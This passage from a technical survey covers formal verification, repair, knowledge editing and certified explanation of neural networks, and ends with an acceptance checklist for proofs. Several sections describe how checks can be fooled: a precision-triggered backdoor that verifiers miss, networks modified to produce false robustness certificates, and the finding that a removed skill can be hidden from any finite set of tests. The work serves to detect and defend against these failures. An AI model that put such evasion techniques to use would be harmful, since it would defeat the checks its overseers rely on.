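| SST-2, BERT | 105 | 23% | 57% | 65% | 94% | 93% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 47 | 37% | 36% | 44% | 81% | 84% |
| RTE, BERT | 50 | 39% | 40% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

WARP generalised better to new attacks than fine-tuning the whole network, but on RTE it still scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. It also lowered accuracy on other texts by 7 to 16 percentage points, a large drop for repairing about a hundred texts or fewer.

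WARP's main guarantee is fairly weak, because fine-tuning the whole network also corrected every text on the repair list, and a developer can confirm this by running the network on the list. The linear programs described earlier can cover infinitely many inputs, or prove that no change to the layer being repaired in a decoupled network would work. If WARP fails to finish, however, a suitable change may still exist.

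### Editing facts without a guarantee

Knowledge editing aims to change what a language model states as fact, such as the name of an office holder. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat some of a transformer's ordinary layers as a memory that maps a subject to facts about it. ROME adjusts one layer so that a subject maps to a new fact, and MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. Hsu and colleagues class both as heuristics without formal guarantees.

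Researchers judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still gives it when the question is rephrased, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The last two measures correspond to generalisation and drawdown in repair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, report that accumulated edits can conflict or even make the model collapse. They rate ROME and MEMIT poorly on all three measures under continued editing. One edit with an earlier method should have made a model give 2006 as the year an athletics competition began. The model answered "Armand", and gave 2006 as the release date of a television season.

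Wang and colleagues' method stores edits in copies of a layer, monitors each copy's errors, and discards and retrains the worst. They tested it with up to 1,000 edits on models including LLaMA-3-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT. The tests measured success rates, but they can't guarantee that an edit works, because no list of test questions covers every way of asking about a fact.

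### Proofs that use a network's internal structure

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a network produce its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to shorten proofs of how well a model performs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights.

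The networks all work in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the network copies the number that receives the most. One proof of accuracy simply runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the structure of the network to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst about their order. Still shorter proofs also simplify the tables of attention scores:

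| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof must allow for the largest error that anything left out of an explanation could cause. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one part of the network to the next, even when the actual errors are small. This is a serious obstacle for models with dozens of layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the same effect makes the method useful for grading explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

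Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour while the remaining parts stay at constant values. Most programs test candidate circuits on sampled inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead places the circuit and the full network side by side and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input near the given images. Its basic algorithm works like the deletion method for explanations, but removes neurons or filters instead of freeing features.

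The two problems differ because adding a part to a circuit can make it less accurate. Suppose a circuit combines three parts by "exclusive or", where one computes the right answer and the other two both compute x₁ and so cancel out. Removing just one of the cancelling parts breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which this cannot happen. Under those conditions, every circuit needs at least one part from each of certain groups, and the smallest circuits are hitting sets of these groups, much as abductive explanations are hitting sets of contrastive ones.

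They tested small image classifiers of the kind used in verification research, and no language models:

| Data set | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 47% | 16 filters | 19 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19% | 13 neurons | 16 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28% | 29 filters | 30 filters | 17 minutes |
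| TaxiNet (runway images) | 10% | 6 filters | 7 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed to match the network on some inputs close to the images. Adding an average of one to three parts made them reliable.

### Proving what an edit does

Uddin and colleagues prove how a network behaves after someone changes it, for example by switching off neurons to remove a dangerous ability, whereas a certified circuit describes the unchanged network. Their proofs establish that, for every input in a region, the changed network has lost one skill and kept another. The skills are simple, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks.

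Their largest network has two layers, four attention heads and 64 numbers per token. The team found no separate set of components responsible for the skill in that network, so the edit blocks attention at chosen positions. Bound propagation proved that the skill stays absent when embeddings move by up to 0.0091, and an attack first brought it back at 0.03. Whether the skill can return between those distances is unknown. An SMT solver gives exact answers, but only for smaller networks. It handled a transformer with eight numbers per token, but a query on one with twelve exceeded the five-minute limit when embeddings were allowed to vary.

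Developers normally check such edits by testing, which can miss a surviving skill. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 that shows the skill when its output is above zero:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.05.

At x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the output is −0.05, so the skill seems to be gone, but it is still there between 0.45 and 0.55. Uddin and colleagues prove that one can hide a skill this way from any finite set of tests, even if each test depends on the earlier answers, unless the tester chooses tests at random or can look inside the network.

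This also happened by accident. Among 160 small networks with four or five inputs, three edits passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, yet a solver found inputs on which the skill survived. These inputs made up less than two millionths of the input space, so an ordinary user would probably never find them, but an attacker might search for them. The theorem concerns continuous inputs, but the number of prompts of limited length is finite, so tiny language models can be tested exhaustively. For large models, exhaustive testing is possible in principle but impractical.

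### Reasoning about a simpler stand-in

If a model is too large for a solver, one can extract a simpler model that imitates it, such as a decision tree, a program or an automaton, and reason about that instead. What is proved about the simpler model carries over to the original only if there is a bound on how far the two can differ. For example, if a solver proves that the simpler model g outputs at least m on every input in X, and another proof shows that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for all those inputs, then the original f outputs at least m − δ on them. The trees distilled from boosted models had only been shown to agree with the originals on a test set, which gives no such bound. Hadad and colleagues' circuits have a proved δ, but only for inputs near the chosen images.

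Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose using a weighted automaton as a stand-in for a language model. A weighted automaton has a finite set of states and a weight for each move between them, and it scores a text by adding up the weights of all the paths that match it. To build one, a program records the transformer's output in a table for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length, then compresses the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

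Their theory covers a transformer with one attention layer. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which processes tokens one by one and keeps a running average. That network requires the last token from the start, so it cannot process an arbitrary text from left to right. The paper's formula also divides by the sum of the exponentials at the end, although the running average already includes that division. A program can still fit an automaton despite these problems, because the table requires only the transformer's outputs.

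Agarwal and colleagues compare the automaton with the model using a statistical test of whether the probabilities the two assign to texts differ by at most ε, summed over all texts. If so, the model's probability of producing a text from any given set is at most ε/2 higher than the automaton's. With ε = 0.02, even if the automaton is proved never to produce a forbidden text, the model could still produce one in up to 1% of its replies. The test itself can also be wrong with a small probability.

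If a program proves that the stand-in and the network are equivalent, any guarantee about the stand-in also holds for the network. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train small networks on family relations and graphs, extract a logical formula from each network, and prove that the formula and the network agree on every permitted structure of any finite size. For example, one network's final value is about −8.4 for a person with no father in the data and about 15.4 for a person with one, so its formula is "there is someone who is x's father". Of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks, 74 produced a network proved to compute the intended rule. These networks have at most 12 hidden neurons and a structure designed for extraction, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic.

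## Checking the solver, the encoding and the specification

When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, the result is about a set of constraints and can be wrong for the model people use. The solver may have a bug, the constraints may differ from the program that runs, or the specification may not express what its author wanted.

### Bugs in an explainer

Audemard and colleagues had presented the explanations from PyXAI, the library that rectified the loan tree, as faithful because PyXAI computes them from the model itself. In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva tested this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* by checking PyXAI's explanations against the formal definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations. They counted abductive explanations that failed to guarantee the prediction separately from those that guaranteed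 it but contained an unnecessary feature.

PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, where they admit one bug and dispute most of the other errors. The bug affected random forests in which equal numbers of trees vote for each class. According to PyXAI's *Random Forest Explanations*, class 1 needs more than half of the votes, so a tie should give class 0, but the explainer did not apply this rule properly. Forests with an odd number of trees were unaffected because they can't tie. Suppose a forest has four trees and an explainer counts ties as class 1. When it explains a prediction of class 1, its solver doesn't treat inputs with a 2–2 vote as counterexamples, although the forest puts them in class 0. The explainer can then call a set of features sufficient when it isn't. The developers say that such errors were infrequent and that they have fixed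 the bug.

Unnecessary features were much more common, and the developers attribute them to a difference in definitions. The study defined minimality over features, whereas PyXAI defines it over the conditions that the trees test. In an example from the developers' reply, a model approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and are also either unvaccinated or no older than 30. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, age alone is sufficient. PyXAI also returns "over 5 and unvaccinated", where vaccination is unnecessary by the study's definition. But that explanation also covers an unvaccinated 60-year-old, and "aged 25" does not, so the developers' defence is reasonable here.

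The developers also say in their reply that two incorrect contrastive explanations in the study disappear once PyXAI uses the domain theory that links conditions on the same feature. The algorithm is therefore not at fault, but a user who leaves the theory out could still get a wrong explanation.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verification competitions mostly detect false proofs by comparing tools, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every instance without a known counterexample in a vision-transformer benchmark. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

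Zhou and colleagues hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks by training the networks to misclassify certain inputs while resisting the attacks that verifiers normally use to find counterexamples. Any tool that claims to have proved one of these instances has made a mistake, and the test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every instance in the version used in the 2025 competition has a counterexample. A tool that never proves anything would make no mistakes on that version, so the benchmark can reveal bugs but can't establish that a verifier is reliable.

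### Proofs that fail under rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results of calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 1.

Rounding can make a program violate a property that is provably true in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that a 32-bit floating-point implementation returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x, 15.000003.

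An attacker can make the difference far larger. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons to an MNIST network. These neurons compute sums like the one above and change the network's predictions when the result shows that the network is running in a particular environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another responded to the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and software. On one GPU setup, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. The team ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images, and none reliably detected the backdoor triggered by precision.

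How much this matters for ordinary networks is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors of its own. It computes a number L that limits how fast the predicted class can lose its lead as the input changes. It certifies an input within distance ε if

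lead > L × ε.

For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search starting from certified test images found none. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding can erase small differences between classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

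Rounding is therefore a small risk for an ordinary 32-bit network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. Lower precision also increases the risk. At 16 bits, Murray's false certificates for the unmodified networks appeared at distances up to 0.009.

Repaired networks need extra care because the smallest change that meets a specification often puts the output exactly on its limit, where a rounding error can violate it. In the earlier interval repair, f(x) had to stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5, and lowering the first neuron's weight to 0.8 was enough. But the nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.8 is about 0.80000001, so f(1) falls just below −0.8. Setting the weight to 0.7 and the neuron's constant to 0.07 keeps the output between −0.77 and −0.42, which leaves room for rounding.

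The same precaution works for proofs. Uddin and colleagues estimate that rounding changes their small networks' outputs by about 10⁻¹³. For one of these networks, they repeat their main proofs with a slack of 10⁻⁹, so the property must hold by at least that much. Murray's own certifier calculates the slack needed for each input, requiring the lead to exceed L × ε plus a bound on the rounding error. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10. However, it handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the program itself is unverified, although Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant.

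Verifying the network's program code directly would avoid the mismatch, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and incorrect verdicts on 3%, so about one in five verdicts was wrong.

### Specifications that miss the point

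A specification can be wrong in a single word, and a solver will still enforce it perfectly. The bank employee wanted to refuse everyone with an income of 30 or less, but the *Rectification* page of PyXAI's documentation phrases the rule as "lower than 30". The original tree accepts an applicant who earns exactly 30 and has repaid a loan. Under the employee's rule this applicant would be refused, but under the documented rule they would still be accepted.

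Using the wrong logical connective causes similar trouble. Competition specifications describe counterexamples, so a robustness specification must describe an input on which at least one other class outscores the predicted one. If the conditions for the other classes are joined with "and" instead of "or", the solver looks for an input on which all of them outscore the predicted class. If it finds that none exists, it has proved only that the predicted class never comes last. Contradictory conditions on the input are also a problem, because no input satisfies them and any property can be verified trivially. Asking the solver for an input that meets these conditions alone exposes the mistake.

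Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's first specification language lacked a well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 of the language, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

Even a correct specification covers only the inputs in its region. The interval repair with a weight of 0.8 gives f(0.4) = −0.32, which is above the limit of −0.4, but the specification doesn't cover this input because its region starts at x = 0.5. Before relying on a proof, a developer can count how many recorded inputs fall inside the region. If the region is a box, the deployed system can also compare each new input with the box's bounds and flag those outside.

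### Certified explainers and checkable proofs

One way to rule out bugs is to prove the program correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, did this for algorithms that explain monotonic classifiers. They used the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, and then generated the explainer's code from the proofs. They also extended the result to stable classifiers, a larger family, and report that the method scales. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, worked on listing explanations, also for monotonic classifiers.

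The loan tree is monotonic, so a certified explainer could handle it, but most forests and neural networks are not. The guarantee holds only if the classifier really is monotonic. In 2024, Marques-Silva left certification for other models and other kinds of query to future research.

Proving a whole neural-network verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, a verifier can output a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits and gives a contradiction for each final case. For example, the earlier branch-and-bound proof that f(x) ≥ −1.2 has a case where the second neuron is off. This case requires x ≤ 1, but a violation there would require x > 1.2.

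The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic and make sure no case is missing. Users must still trust the checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that developers can write it in a language suited to formal verification. One certified checker already exists.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and that storing them may take a lot of memory even for small networks. Few verifiers produce them. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present one that does. It combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests. A valid proof covers only the constraints and specification that the verifier received,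 so it doesn't catch rounding problems or a badly written rule.

### Re-running results on the deployed model

Running each counterexample on the deployed model is the check that takes the least compute, because it needs only one prediction. If the model's behavior doesn't match the solver's result, either the solver or the encoding is wrong.

This check can also confirm that each feature in an abductive explanation is needed, because the deletion algorithm finds a counterexample for each feature it keeps. For the explanation {I, R}, the algorithm found two refused applicants, and the bank can run both through its own system. The bank then has to trust a solver only for the proof that I and R are sufficient, and a second solver can repeat that proof. Tests on the deployed model can refute the proof but not confirm it, because a violation can lie between the tested inputs, as it did in some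 of Uddin and colleagues' edited networks.

Borderline counterexamples need a clear rule. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≥ −1, which the running example only just meets because f(1) = −1. If judges allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, x = 1 counts as a counterexample because −1 is below −0.9999. One tool could then correctly prove the specification while another got credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 to prevent this. The organisers now run every counterexample in a fixed version of standard software, and the input must meet the specification's input conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output violates the specification only when the tolerance is applied still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

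The competition's scoring also makes "unknown" a reasonable answer. A correct result earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being correct. Someone using the result in a safety-critical system has reason to require a higher chance than that.

### An acceptance checklist

| Result | Ask for | Re-test | Treat as unknown |
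|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The definition used (features or conditions, exact values or ranges), the domain theory, and any limit on distance or probability | Run one counterexample per listed feature on the deployed model. Have a second solver check sufficiency. | Whether a feature is needed, if the solver timed out on it. Predictions for inputs that break the domain theory or exceed the distance limit. |
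| Verification result | The specification, the exact network file, the number format, the slack, and a checkable proof if the tool can produce one | Run any counterexample on the deployed model. For a proof, run the checker or a second verifier, search for counterexamples on the deployed model, and confirm that some input meets the conditions. | Timeouts, proofs that the checker rejects, proofs with less slack than the possible rounding error, counterexamples that need a tolerance, and all inputs outside the region. |
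| Repair | The specification, the slack, and whether the guarantee covers single inputs, slices or a whole region | Verify the final network in the format that will run. Measure drawdown on labelled examples not used in the repair. For a rectified tree, have a solver search for violations of the rule and for changed decisions that the rule does not require. | Behaviour outside the specification, and whether any repair exists when one method finds none. |
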